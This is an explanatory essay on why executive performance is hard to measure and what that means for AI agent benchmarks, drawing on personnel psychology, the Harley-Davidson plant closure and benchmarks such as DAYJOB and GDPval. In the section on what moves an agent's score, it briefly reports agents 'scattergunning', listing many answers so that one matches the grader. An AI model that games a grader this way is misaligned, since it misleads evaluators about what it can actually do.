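# Why executive-level reliability is hard to measure, and what that means for evaluating AI agents

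## What executive work is and what it means to measure it

Executive-level reliability is how consistently a senior manager, or a machine in a senior manager's place, does the job well. Psychologists and economists have spent about a century trying to measure how good managers are, mostly so that organisations could pick better ones. Such measurements now have a second use in evaluating AI agents, which are AI models that work toward a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company's accounts. A firm considering giving an agent a budget and a staff wants to know how often the agent will make serious mistakes. Forecasters want to know when agents will be fit for such posts.

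Companies already use agents at scale to write code, do research, talk to customers and operate office software, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the AI developer Anthropic published in January 2026. In another 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described a team of three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator) that produced complete applications on their own in coding sessions lasting several hours. The planner does work a little like management, but most of the other work in these examples is skilled work to somebody else's specification. Executive work differs from that in ways that matter for measurement.

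### What executives do

Executives spend most of their working time talking with other people. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, collected a week of diary data on 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries, through daily phone calls to the CEOs or their assistants. The average CEO spent 70% of working time interacting with other people and the rest on activities such as travel and preparing for those interactions. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School found a similar pattern when they tracked 27 heads of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks. Moore (2018), in *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time*, reports that these CEOs averaged 37 meetings a week, which took up about 72% of their work time.

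The management scholar John Kotter recorded how general managers spent their days. Their conversations were short, often unplanned and full of jokes, and they seldom gave orders or seemed to decide anything big. The Open University's *Managing and managing people* reports Kotter's explanation that senior managers have to work out what to do despite great uncertainty and a flood of possibly relevant information, then get it done through many people over whom they have little direct control. They use these conversations to do both, which leaves very little for an evaluator to inspect. If a factory runs well, its engineers and supervisors ran it, and the executive's contribution is somewhere in a few hundred conversations.

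Executives partly choose their own goals, because working out what to do is part of the job. Moore reports that the CEOs in the Harvard study spent 43% of their time on an agenda they had set at the start of the quarter and about 36% reacting to whatever came up. Judging executives only by whether they reached their goals therefore lets them set part of the standard they are judged by, but a judge who uses different goals has to justify them.

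The effect of a decision also depends on the firm and on its other decisions. A price cut may make sense for a company with idle machines but not for one that already cannot fill its orders. Bandiera and colleagues model a simple version of this with two styles of CEO and two types of firm. A firm's output is λ + Δ if the CEO's style suits the firm and λ if it does not, where λ stands for everything particular to the firm and Δ for the gain from a good match. They estimate that 17% of the firms they studied had the wrong kind of CEO. Dividing CEOs into two styles is crude, but if the model is roughly right, the same conduct should be rated differently depending on the firm.

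Finally, the consequences of executive work come late. About 200 firms in the sample had financial accounts from both before and after the CEO's appointment. Those that appointed what the researchers call a "leader", a CEO who tends to hold large meetings across departments, became more productive than the others, but only about three years after the appointment.

### One decision, three verdicts

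An executive, human or AI, might decide to close one plant and expand another. Harley-Davidson announced on January 30, 2018 that it would close its assembly plant in Kansas City and move the work to York, Pennsylvania. The company expected $170 to $200 million in restructuring costs and about $75 million in capital spending over two years, and savings of $65 to $75 million a year after 2020 (Scaysbrook, 2018, *Harley-Davidson to Close Kansas City Manufacturing Plant*).

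At the board meeting, a director could judge only the reasoning and the forecast. Both looked defensible. US sales had dropped 8.5% in 2017, and a second assembly plant may well have seemed unnecessary.

At year end the same decision looked expensive. Harley-Davidson booked $102.4 million of consolidation costs in 2018, and the savings were still two years away (Harley-Davidson, 2019). Operating income from motorcycles fell 30.4%, and the operating margin fell from 12.3% to 8.5%. Restructuring charges of $93.4 million equaled about half of the fall in income, and the company also blamed tariffs and recalls for its weak fourth quarter. Anyone who judged the decision by that year's profit would have marked it down largely for costs the company had announced in advance.

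Harley-Davidson forecast a motorcycle margin of 14.1 to 14.6% for 2023, well above the 2018 figure, but it is hard to say how much the plant decision contributed. By then the company had a different chief executive and a different strategy. The 2023 margin also excluded the electric-motorcycle business, which the company had carved out and which expected to lose over $100 million that year. It was also too early to judge whether the plan had paid off. The company first estimated that it would cost $245 to $275 million and that the savings would repay this in three to four years from the start of 2021, so even a plan exactly on schedule would still have been in the red in January 2023.

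Matt Levatich, the chief executive who made the announcement, left before any of this happened. He stepped down in February 2020, after US sales had fallen for a fifth straight year. Coppola (2020), in *Harley-Davidson starts search for a CEO*, quotes an analyst who thought the company was finally working out what to sell: "The board members and investors were just not willing to wait."

These verdicts all concern money. Fortune (2018) reported that Kansas City would lose about 800 jobs and York would gain 450, and that the steelworkers' union felt "blindsided". By August the company was talking about 300 new employees at York by the following year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Trump’s crosshairs, Harley-Davidson expanding in York County* (2018). Whether a verdict on the executive should also count jobs is a question of values that later financial accounts can't settle.

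### Criteria, runs and rubrics

In psychology, a criterion is a standard for judging how well someone has done their work, such as a rating, a profit figure or a promotion. The directors' approval, the 2018 margin and the 2023 margin are three criteria for judging the same decision. A criterion can leave out part of good performance (criterion deficiency) or reflect things other than performance (criterion contamination), and the 2018 margin does both.

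Validity is how far the evidence supports what someone concludes from a score, so it is a property of the conclusion more than of the score. The 8.5% margin is a good measure of what Harley-Davidson earned on its motorcycles in 2018, but it is weak evidence that the company's chief executive chose badly.

In tests of AI agents, a run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, which Anthropic calls a trial. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together. Similarly, someone judging a chief executive usually sees the work of a whole private office. A rubric is a written list of points that a person or another AI model uses to grade a piece of work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, which developers use to compare systems.

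Anthropic's guide also advises writing such tasks so that two experts in the field would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. This is sensible for software, where the code either runs or does not, but the guide concedes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is thorough enough. The plant decision would fail the rule, since two experienced directors could read the same proposal and disagree. Benchmark designers who follow the rule will therefore tend to leave out the tasks that most resemble executive work, which makes a high score on the remaining tasks weaker evidence than it looks of how well an agent would do an executive's job.

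### Two meanings of "reliability"

In psychology, reliability is usually a property of scores. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of testing, treats each score as a true score plus some error. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, gives its definition of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between individuals:

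reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Measurement reliability is high when the same work gets much the same score from a second judge or on a second marking. "Executive-level reliability" uses the word in its everyday sense of doing the work well time after time, which is more clearly called dependability.

An agent can perform unreliably even when its work is measured reliably, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a tester gives an agent the plant decision ten times, always with the same company file. In six runs the agent produces a sound plan, and in the other four it forgets the severance costs or closes the factory that makes the best-selling model. Two judges grade all ten plans and agree on every one. Measurement reliability is as high as it can be, but the agent is too unreliable to be put in charge. Now suppose an executive handles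 such decisions soundly every time, but a judge who cares about savings gives the work nine out of ten and a judge who cares about jobs gives it four. The scores are too inconsistent to be useful, even though the executive is reliable.

The formula gives lower reliability when candidates are closer in ability, which is awkward for senior posts. If the judges' errors have a variance of 4 and the candidates' true scores a variance of 36, reliability is 36/40, or 0.9. If the field is then narrowed to a shortlist of strong candidates whose true scores have a variance of 1, reliability drops to 1/5, or 0.2, although the judges are as careful as before.

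With people, it is also hard to tell whether inconsistent scores come from the test or from the performance. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) reports that when US Marine riflemen took the same practical tests twice, the test-retest reliability was .73 for land navigation but only .45 for live fire with a rifle. The shooting test may have been poor, or the men may have shot better on some days than on others, but we can't tell which from the retest figure alone. The two are easier to separate with an agent. A tester can have several judges grade the same output to isolate variation in the judging, then restart the agent from the same point many times to see how much its work varies. That variation matters more than a single success rate suggests. By Anthropic's arithmetic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs succeeds three times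 in a row only about 42% of the time.

### The criterion problem

Rerunning an agent helps only if the tester knows what a good result is. Psychologists have had trouble defining good results from the start, and they call this the criterion problem. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, trace it back to 1917 and observe that most, if not all, of the pioneers of industrial psychology worked on it at some point.

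Early testers gave little thought to how they measured success. The US Army tested some 1.75 million men during the First World War, and employers took up the method in the 1920s. According to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991), those employment tests failed fairly consistently to predict who would do well. The results were worse for executives, and two researchers found that intelligence scores and managerial success were negatively correlated. The tests may have been bad, but the measures of success may also have been bad.

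The best-known case comes from the Second World War. To check its selection tests, the Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed the training, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest, so the tests were very good at predicting who would finish. Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins then tried a criterion closer to performance in combat. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly beside and two they would not. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

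That result is less damning than it sounds. Most of the weakest scorers had failed training and never reached combat, which shrinks any correlation. The nominations were also fellow pilots' opinions of fighting ability, and those contain errors. Jenkins couldn't check how accurate the nominations were, because no better measure of combat performance existed.

Gottfredson calls the criterion problem one of the most important and most difficult in personnel research. A researcher can check a selection test against later job performance, but there is generally nothing further to check the measure of job performance against. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the missing standard the "ultimate criterion", meaning the complete final goal of the selection or training, but it is an abstraction that no one can score. That leaves people to argue about what the organisation wants, and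 Austin and Villanova find competing values in that argument. Researchers published thousands of articles on criteria after 1950 without settling it. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society of industrial psychologists, says that the theory is now better understood than ever and that the modern workforce complicates the problem further.

Most of this research dealt with jobs far simpler than an executive's. A rifleman does not choose the war's objectives, and he sees the result of a shot at once. Some of the added difficulty would surely remain if an AI agent had run Harley-Davidson in 2018, because the savings would still have started in 2021 and the tariffs would still have come. Other difficulties may apply only to people. For example, a developer can ask an agent to make the same decision thirty more times with no memory of the first,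 which nobody could have asked of Levatich. So for each obstacle, we need to ask whether it comes from the nature of executive work or from the fact that executives, until now, have been human.

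## What a measure leaves out and what it wrongly lets in

Thorndike's ultimate criterion for a plant manager would be everything the company hired the manager to achieve, including results that appear after the manager has left. Some of this hasn't happened by the time the manager is evaluated, and some leaves no record, so every practical measure is an approximation.

A measure of job performance can leave out part of the job (deficiency) or include something other than performance (contamination), and the same measure can easily do both. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the example of a written training exam, where marks may depend too much on a recruit's verbal skill and not reflect whether the recruit can handle the equipment.

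### A plant manager and a quarterly figure

Suppose a company makes the same pump at two plants and judges each manager by quarterly output. The first manager has old machines and ships 10,000 pumps. She stops the lines for maintenance and staff training, which reduces her output by 400 pumps. The second manager ships 11,000 pumps, postpones all maintenance and trains nobody. His newer machines would give any manager about 1,500 extra pumps. By quarterly output, he is ahead by 1,000 pumps.

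The newer machines are a source of contamination. Without the 1,500 pumps they added, he has 9,500, and she is ahead by 500. The measure is also deficient because it omits maintenance and training. If hers prevent breakdowns that would have cut output by 900 pumps over the next year, her lead grows to 1,400. An accountant could correct for the machines, at least roughly, by comparing them, but no one can correct for maintenance and training from output figures alone, because those figures don't show the breakdowns that were prevented.

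In 1950 the psychologists Brogden and Taylor named two further faults, which SIOP lists alongside deficiency and contamination. Both could appear if head office tried to repair its measure by having an inspector score maintenance from 1 to 10. One is scale unit bias, which means that equal steps on the scale may not be equal in value. Going from 2 to 3 might mean a press now has a working safety guard, while going from 9 to 10 might mean fresh paint.

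Head office would then have to combine the two marks, and it could choose the wrong weights, an error called criterion distortion. Suppose the first manager gets 6 for output and 9 for maintenance, while the second gets 8 and 3. With equal weights, the first manager scores higher, by 7.5 to 5.5. If output counts for 80%, the second scores higher, by 7.0 to 6.6. The order flips once output counts for more than 75%, and head office can't find the right weight without the ultimate criterion.

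The National Research Council notes that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor. If the company sends its graduates to the newest plants, for example, a degree will appear to predict good management. Deficiency is most serious when the predictor is related to the part of the job that the measure omits. Patient people may be better at maintenance and training, but a study that judged managers by quarterly output would probably find patience useless.

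### Managers weigh performance differently

Someone has to choose the weights, and experienced managers don't all choose the same ones. In *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings* (2002), Rotundo and Sackett asked 504 managers at 15 organisations to each rate 34 short written profiles from 1 to 5. The profiles described imaginary employees in a job the manager supervised (accountant, nurse, administrative assistant, cashier or machine operator). Each profile described how well the person did the core tasks, how helpful they were to the organisation and its staff, and whether they did harmful things such as spreading rumours or fighting with coworkers. Rotundo and Sackett then ran a regression for each manager to estimate how much each of these three factors counted towards the ratings.

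On average, the managers gave task performance a weight of .50, harmful behaviour −.52 and helpfulness .29, but individual weights ranged from .02 to .79 for task performance and from .01 to .61 for helpfulness. The managers fell into three groups: some put most weight on task performance, some on harmful behaviour, and some gave the two equally large weights. Differences between organisations didn't explain this variation, and age, gender, education and experience explained little.

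The extreme weights exaggerate how much the managers disagree. Each manager's weights are estimated from only 32 different profiles, and a rough calculation from the published results suggests that noise alone would give the weights a standard deviation of around .1, close to the observed .11 to .13. Rotundo and Sackett's further tests did find significant variation between managers for most of the ingredients, so the differences are real but probably modest.

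These jobs also had fairly settled duties, such as a cashier's duty to give the right change. Directors judging a plant closure can disagree about whether the lost jobs count at all, so a measure that one director considers complete can look deficient to another.

### Benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade

Benchmark designers face the same choice about what to include, and they seem to decide largely by what they can grade. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. It used a language model to match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to the occupations and skills in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. No single benchmark covered more than 47.8% of the occupational part of the catalogue, and all 43 together covered 56.5%.

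The occupational coverage figures that Wang and colleagues list for benchmarks seem to be percentages of job families, although *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the study, describes them as percentages of "work activities". The catalogue has 23 families, and every figure is a multiple of 1/23 (47.8% is 11 families and 56.5% is 13). If the figures do count families, a benchmark gets credit for a whole family by including a single task from it, and its coverage of actual work activities is probably much lower.

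Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. The same article puts US employment in management at 11 million people, against 5.2 million in computer and mathematical jobs, which dominate the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work as digital, so a shortage of computer-based tasks doesn't explain the neglect. They blame "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers prefer tasks with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

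The 88% figure may make management look easier to test than it is. A language model labeled tasks as digital based on their written descriptions. A video call in which a manager talks an engineer out of resigning would presumably get that label, but it is hard to see how a script would grade it. Skills that involve interacting with others also get very little coverage, even though chief executives spend about 70% of their working time interacting with people.

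Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how the filter works on individual tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 250 experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks at work. The collection now has 1,490 task instances in 55 subfields. Each must have an output that a grader can check against a reference or an unambiguous rubric. Agents' Last Exam gives "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a bad task, because it has no objectively correct answer. The acceptable version is "Reproduce the game mota.exe using RPGMaker XP", because a script can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. This version is still hard, but it doesn't require the agent to design a game.

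For the Harley-Davidson plant decision, the acceptable version would be something like "Calculate the restructuring cost from these files". An agent could get the cost exactly right without showing any judgment about whether to close the plant.

Sun and colleagues report covering all 55 subfields, but they drew up that list themselves by grouping occupations with similar software-based workflows. The current version has 122 public tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Nineteen are in business and finance, and there is no management category. The sample business tasks are to turn a company's annual filing into structured data and to price a set of stock options.

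Agents have improved quickly on this kind of work. The best agent in Sun and colleagues' paper passed 24.0% of the tasks. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and Snorkel AI now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro at 43.4%. The task set changed during this period, so the size of the rise is approximate. If an agent eventually passes nearly all the tasks, that will show it can do specified professional work in dozens of fields, which would be impressive and economically important. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent could decide which work to do.

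### Briefs that already contain the answer

Whoever writes a good brief does part of an executive's job before the agent starts, by noticing a problem, deciding that it matters and working out what a solution should look like. Requests inside companies are usually vaguer. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as loosely worded, with constraints that outsiders can't see. Its survey of 27 companies with AI products found that 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved those products.

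*DAYJOB*, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, puts some of the vagueness back. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) estimate that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for each of its 50 healthcare tasks and 16.6 hours for each of its 80 finance tasks. The median request is 42.5 words long in healthcare and 62.5 in the publicly available finance tasks, compared with 307 in GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments. The shortest healthcare request asks only for "a brief document for this case", to be used at a hospital's next morbidity and mortality meeting. The agent also gets a folder of typically 15 to 20 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date.

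Many of the tasks contain a problem that the request doesn't mention. In one, a fund administrator asks whether anything should stop a new client's first reports from going out. Someone has read a share price in South African cents as a price in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding back the reports, but it missed the $25.7 million error. A measure that recorded only the recommendation would have counted this as a success.

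In another task, a clinician wants to give a patient with facial weakness a steroid and discharge them. The same model noticed that the symptoms could have a vascular cause, then reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary". The chart gave good reason to question it, and the patient needed urgent checks for a torn artery. This kind of failure matters for executive work because subordinates and advisers often bring an executive the wrong question.

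An attempt passes only if a model judge finds that it meets every criterion in the rubric, typically around 50. On the September 2026 launch leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median pass rates across the 30 configurations were 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured Claude's answers, though criteria about specific facts leave limited room for that. Surge AI has since added a version for tax work.

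Requiring an attempt to meet every criterion is a clear case of Brogden and Taylor's problem of wrong weighting. Every criterion counts equally, so an attempt that misses one trivial point fails just like one that misses the fatal error. Relaxing the rule can let an attempt pass despite a serious error. If an attempt needs only 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. But Finley and colleagues point out that an agent could meet 95% of the fund task's criteria and still give the wrong advice about releasing the reports. A company deciding whether to trust an agent therefore needs to know which criteria it missed.

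DAYJOB still leaves out a good deal of an executive's work. Someone else has chosen the case and put the relevant files in the folder. Experts have also fixed the right answer in advance, which works for a misread currency because any competent accountant who saw the error would agree. The agent must also give its best answer without asking for clarification, whereas an executive who doubted the share price would phone the person who typed it in.

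### Nobody has to live with the result

Both benchmarks end when the agent delivers its files. Agents' Last Exam allows five hours per run, and DAYJOB allows six hours and 1,000 turns, with no human interaction. An agent that recommends holding the fund's reports never has to explain the delay to the client. One DAYJOB criterion requires the agent to say that typing in prices by hand is a control weakness. The agent gets full credit for writing this in a memo, whether or not anyone fixes the weakness by the next quarter.

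This is the same problem as the plant manager's missing maintenance. An agent could get top marks on a hundred separate assignments while leaving many small problems that a permanent manager would have to fix. Another agent might do better over a longer period if it had the chance to notice and correct its own mistakes, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

### What else moves an agent's score

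Whether something contaminates an agent's score depends on what the reader wants to conclude. A company buying a finished product wants to know how the model and harness perform together, but someone asking what the model itself can do should treat the harness as contamination. The harness can have a large effect on the score. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of tasks in the Cursor harness but only 13.2% in Claude Code. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex, so Claude Code isn't simply a poor harness.

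Lu and colleagues conclude that the harness matters as much as the model, but Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model produces about three times as much spread as the choice of harness, at least among well-engineered harnesses. Even on the lower estimate, it would be unwise to read much into the top of the current Agents' Last Exam leaderboard, where the first six entries use four different harnesses and are within 4.9 points of each other.

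Formatting can outweigh content in a benchmark score. Many Agents' Last Exam tasks start with a basic check, such as whether the output file opens, and an agent that fails it gets zero however good the rest of its work is. That may be fair to a client who needs a usable file, but it contaminates the score as a measure of reasoning. Agents can also raise their scores by "scattergunning", or listing many answers in the hope that one matches. Mercor (2026), a company that builds professional benchmarks, revised its APEX-Agents benchmark so that scattergunning earns nothing, and had its experts check that every task had a single correct and well-specified answer. The revision removes some contamination, but it probably adds deficiency, because it leaves out questions with more than one defensible answer, which good professionals often face.

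Limits on time and tools also affect results. Sun and colleagues report that 3.8% of all runs hit their time limit, and 5.7% in one harness. Mercor sets a default of 250 steps and three hours for APEX-Agents, and warns that results from a different revision of its agent may not be comparable. DAYJOB's agents have no web access, so they can't look up the published tasks, but they also can't check an exchange rate or a drug interaction as a professional would.

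Finley and colleagues exclude attempts that end in an error, such as a time-out or a failure at the model's provider. This is sensible when the provider's servers have crashed. But an agent running out of time is a genuine failure, and a measure of dependability should count it.

Published comparisons can also distort results by mixing scales. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page ranks a Google model first with 75.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth with 43.2. The first number is an average that includes partial credit, while the second appears to be the share of tasks passed in full. Snorkel AI gives Kimi an average of 74.4, so almost all of the gap comes from the difference in scoring methods.

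### Data contamination

Data contamination is a narrower problem than criterion contamination. It means that test questions or answers are present in a model's training data. The closest human case is a job applicant who has seen the exam paper. Data contamination causes criterion contamination only if the model scores higher by remembering answers than it would by doing the work. The harness can also contaminate a score when no test material has leaked.

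Agents' Last Exam makes only 150 of its 1,490 task instances public, with a plan to replace those about every six months. But the scores above come from public tasks. Surge AI has published all 50 healthcare tasks and 50 of the finance tasks, along with their rubrics. Each task includes a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to remove the task from their training data, but this works only if they cooperate. The launch scores are unlikely to have been affected much, since the tasks were new, but later models are more likely to have been trained on them.

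Mercor compared models' scores on the public GDPval tasks with their scores on its own held-out extension, which gives some evidence of how much leaked answers might inflate scores. Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6% to 62.9%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 85.2% to 57.8%. Claude Fable 5 fell only from 78.6% to 65.3%, which took it from last of the five models to first. Leaked answers could explain the drops, but the held-out tasks may also be harder or just different. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that private benchmarks are worth paying for. The drops are large enough to take seriously, but they don't show how much each model had memorised.

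### What strict grading buys and what it costs

One advantage of strict, checkable grading is that a deterministic script gives the same file the same score every time. This removes the measurement error that comes from judges, such as two directors who disagree about a strategy paper, and makes small differences between agents easier to detect.

No single test has to cover a whole job, because tests can be combined. Wang and colleagues found that the broadest benchmark touches 58.5% of the skills in their catalogue, while all 43 together touch 85.4%. Psychologists use the term "bandwidth-fidelity dilemma" for the choice between measuring something broad imprecisely and measuring something narrow well. Judge et al. (2013) combined 1,176 correlations from 410 samples of workers and found support for using narrow personality traits to predict job performance.

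Those psychologists, though, could use measures of overall job performance to decide how much each narrow trait should count. No such measure exists for agents in executive posts, so anyone who adds up narrow scores has to guess the weights. The extra breadth is also uneven. Going from the best single benchmark to all 43 apparently adds only two job families. Narrow tests can also miss an agent's failure to combine the abilities they test separately. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that the patient's symptoms might have a vascular cause, so it would probably have passed a quiz on that point, but it failed because it didn't act on what it had noticed.

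Classical test theory gives a simple way to think about the trade. If the errors in a measure are random, then:

correlation with the ultimate criterion = √(measurement reliability) × relevance

Relevance here is the correlation that a measure free of random error would have with the ultimate criterion. Deficiency and contamination both reduce it. Suppose a script-graded test has a perfect reliability of 1 but a relevance of .5, because it covers only the calculations behind an executive decision. It correlates .5 with the ultimate criterion. If a judge instead grades the whole decision with a reliability of .5 and a relevance of .9, the correlation is about .64, so the judge's grade is the better measure even though it is less reliable.

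These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for executive work. But one of the two weaknesses is easier to fix with money. Averaging four judges with independent errors would raise the reliability in the second case from .5 to .8, and the correlation to about .80, while running the script four times on the same file would change nothing. Repeated attempts are also fairly cheap, since one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 on DAYJOB costs about $7 in healthcare and $11 in finance, before grading.

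For executive work, then, benchmark designers are probably giving up too much relevance for reliability, some of which they could get in other ways, such as averaging several judges' scores. Averaging helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If all four would have accepted the steroid prescription, their average is no better than one judge's opinion.

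## Disagreement and bias among the people and models that judge

People who judge managers make many mistakes, and different judges make different ones. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one sample and 2,142 in another. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager in three areas of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. The study used the pattern of agreement among raters to estimate why the ratings varied. High marks from all seven raters pointed to good performance, while unusually high marks from one rater in all three areas pointed to that rater's own tendencies.

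The raters' own tendencies explained 62% of the variation in the first sample and 53% in the second. The managers' performance explained 21% and 25%, and most of the rest was random error. A single rating therefore depends more on the rater than on the manager's performance.

Some of what the study counts as a rater's tendency may reflect what the rater knows about the manager. Each manager had a different set of raters, so the analysis can't distinguish a boss who is generous to everyone from one who thinks highly of this manager. That high opinion might be right, for example if the boss saw the manager persuade a big customer to stay and the other raters didn't. The ratings were also meant to help the managers develop, and the same people might give different ratings if bonuses depended on them.

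### Bosses, peers and subordinates

Psychologists disagree about how much a rating depends on the rater's position and what such differences mean. Scullen and colleagues found only small effects of position for bosses and subordinates, and none for peers. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010) argued in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* that earlier analyses had used the wrong statistical model. In their analysis of two large samples, position explained much more of the variation in ratings than researchers had thought, and general performance explained much less.

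*The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2020) separated several effects that earlier designs had mixed together. Its two samples totaled 734 managers and other employees and about 4,100 raters. General performance and the rater's position contributed most to the reliability of the ratings, and distinctions between areas of performance contributed less.

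These differences could come from bias, or from raters seeing different behavior. Bosses may overrate managers who bring them good news, for example. But if a plant manager writes excellent reports for head office and shouts at the staff, the boss's 8 and the subordinates' 3 can both be accurate. The average, 5.5, would not describe what either group sees.

Ratings alone can't settle the question, because a prejudice that all bosses share produces the same statistical pattern as a fact that only bosses can see. Evidence from outside the ratings would help, such as whether subordinates' ratings predict resignations better than bosses' ratings do. Bosses and subordinates see different parts of a manager's job, so real differences of view probably explain at least part of the effect. If so, a company should report the two scores separately and decide openly how much each should count.

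### How many raters it takes

Interrater reliability is the correlation between the scores that two raters give the same people. For many years the usual figure for supervisors' ratings was .52, from *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996). Zhou, Sackett and colleagues combined 132 samples in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), using a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the result. They estimate reliability at .57 for managers and .68 for other workers, and advise against using their overall estimate of .65.

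The lower figure for managers may mean their work is harder to observe. It could also reflect the narrower range of ability among people whom firms have already selected, which lowers reliability.

Even .57 looks high beside the 21% to 25% of variation that Scullen and colleagues attributed to performance, because they counted only what raters in all positions had in common. Two supervisors can also agree because they see the same side of the manager or share the same prejudices.

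The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of several raters will be. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, then:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If raters' scores correlate at .57, averaging two raters gives a reliability of .73, and averaging three gives about .80. The gains then shrink quickly, and it takes seven raters to reach .90. A middle manager rarely has seven supervisors who know the work well. A chief executive has a board, but its members mostly see the executive in the same meetings and read the same papers.

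Unreliable ratings also make good predictors of performance look weaker than they are, because the observed correlation again shrinks in proportion to the square root of the ratings' reliability. Suppose interview scores correlate .50 with how well managers really perform. A study that measured performance with one supervisor's ratings, which have a reliability of .57, would find a correlation of about .50 × √.57, or .38, and the company might drop a useful interview. With three raters per manager, the study would find about .45.

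Researchers can correct an observed correlation for measurement error by dividing it by the square root of the reliability, but the result depends on which reliability estimate they use. In this example, the true correlation is .50, and the observed correlation of .38 becomes about .52 with the 1996 estimate and .47 with the overall 2024 estimate.

Averaging and the correction both assume that raters' errors are independent. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from real differences in performance, 17 from a preference for confident speakers that every rater shares, and 43 from each rater's separate errors. Two raters' scores will correlate .57, because they share the 40 and the 17. Averaging three raters' scores shrinks the separate errors to about 14, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .80. But performance still accounts for only 40 of the remaining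 71, or 56%. With a thousand raters, the reliability would be almost perfect, but performance would still account for only about 70% of the variance and the preference for confident speakers for the rest.

### Judges who know the result

Knowing the outcome can bias every rater in the same direction. Barry Staw (1975), in *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance*, had groups forecast a company's sales and earnings per share from financial data. He then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The groups that heard good news described their teamwork more favourably, reporting, for example, more cohesion and better communication. Because the feedback was random, better teamwork could not have caused it, so the feedback must have changed the descriptions.

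This was a short exercise in which people described their own groups, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a boardroom. But the effect is a serious problem for anyone who judges an executive's conduct after seeing the results. Directors who have just read that Harley-Davidson's margin fell to 8.5% may well remember the discussion of the plant closure as more rushed than it was. Asking more directors wouldn't help, since they have all read the same accounts.

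A board judging an executive already knows last year's profit and can't set that knowledge aside, but testers of agents can fairly easily keep the result from influencing a judge. They can have the judge grade the agent's plan before they run the simulation that produces the result, or give the record of the agent's work to a judge who never sees the result.

### Experts comparing work blind

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* is the best-known use of blind judging to evaluate AI on professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded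 each attempt.

The blinding wasn't perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model from these signs could have favoured that model or marked it down.

Two experts grading the same piece of work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Coin flips would produce about 50% agreement. The experts disagreed this often even though they shared an occupation and the tasks had detailed instructions. When new experts looked at GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead.

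OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points below the experts' agreement with each other. The experts' own agreement rate isn't high, and the grader's margin above 50% is roughly three-quarters of theirs.

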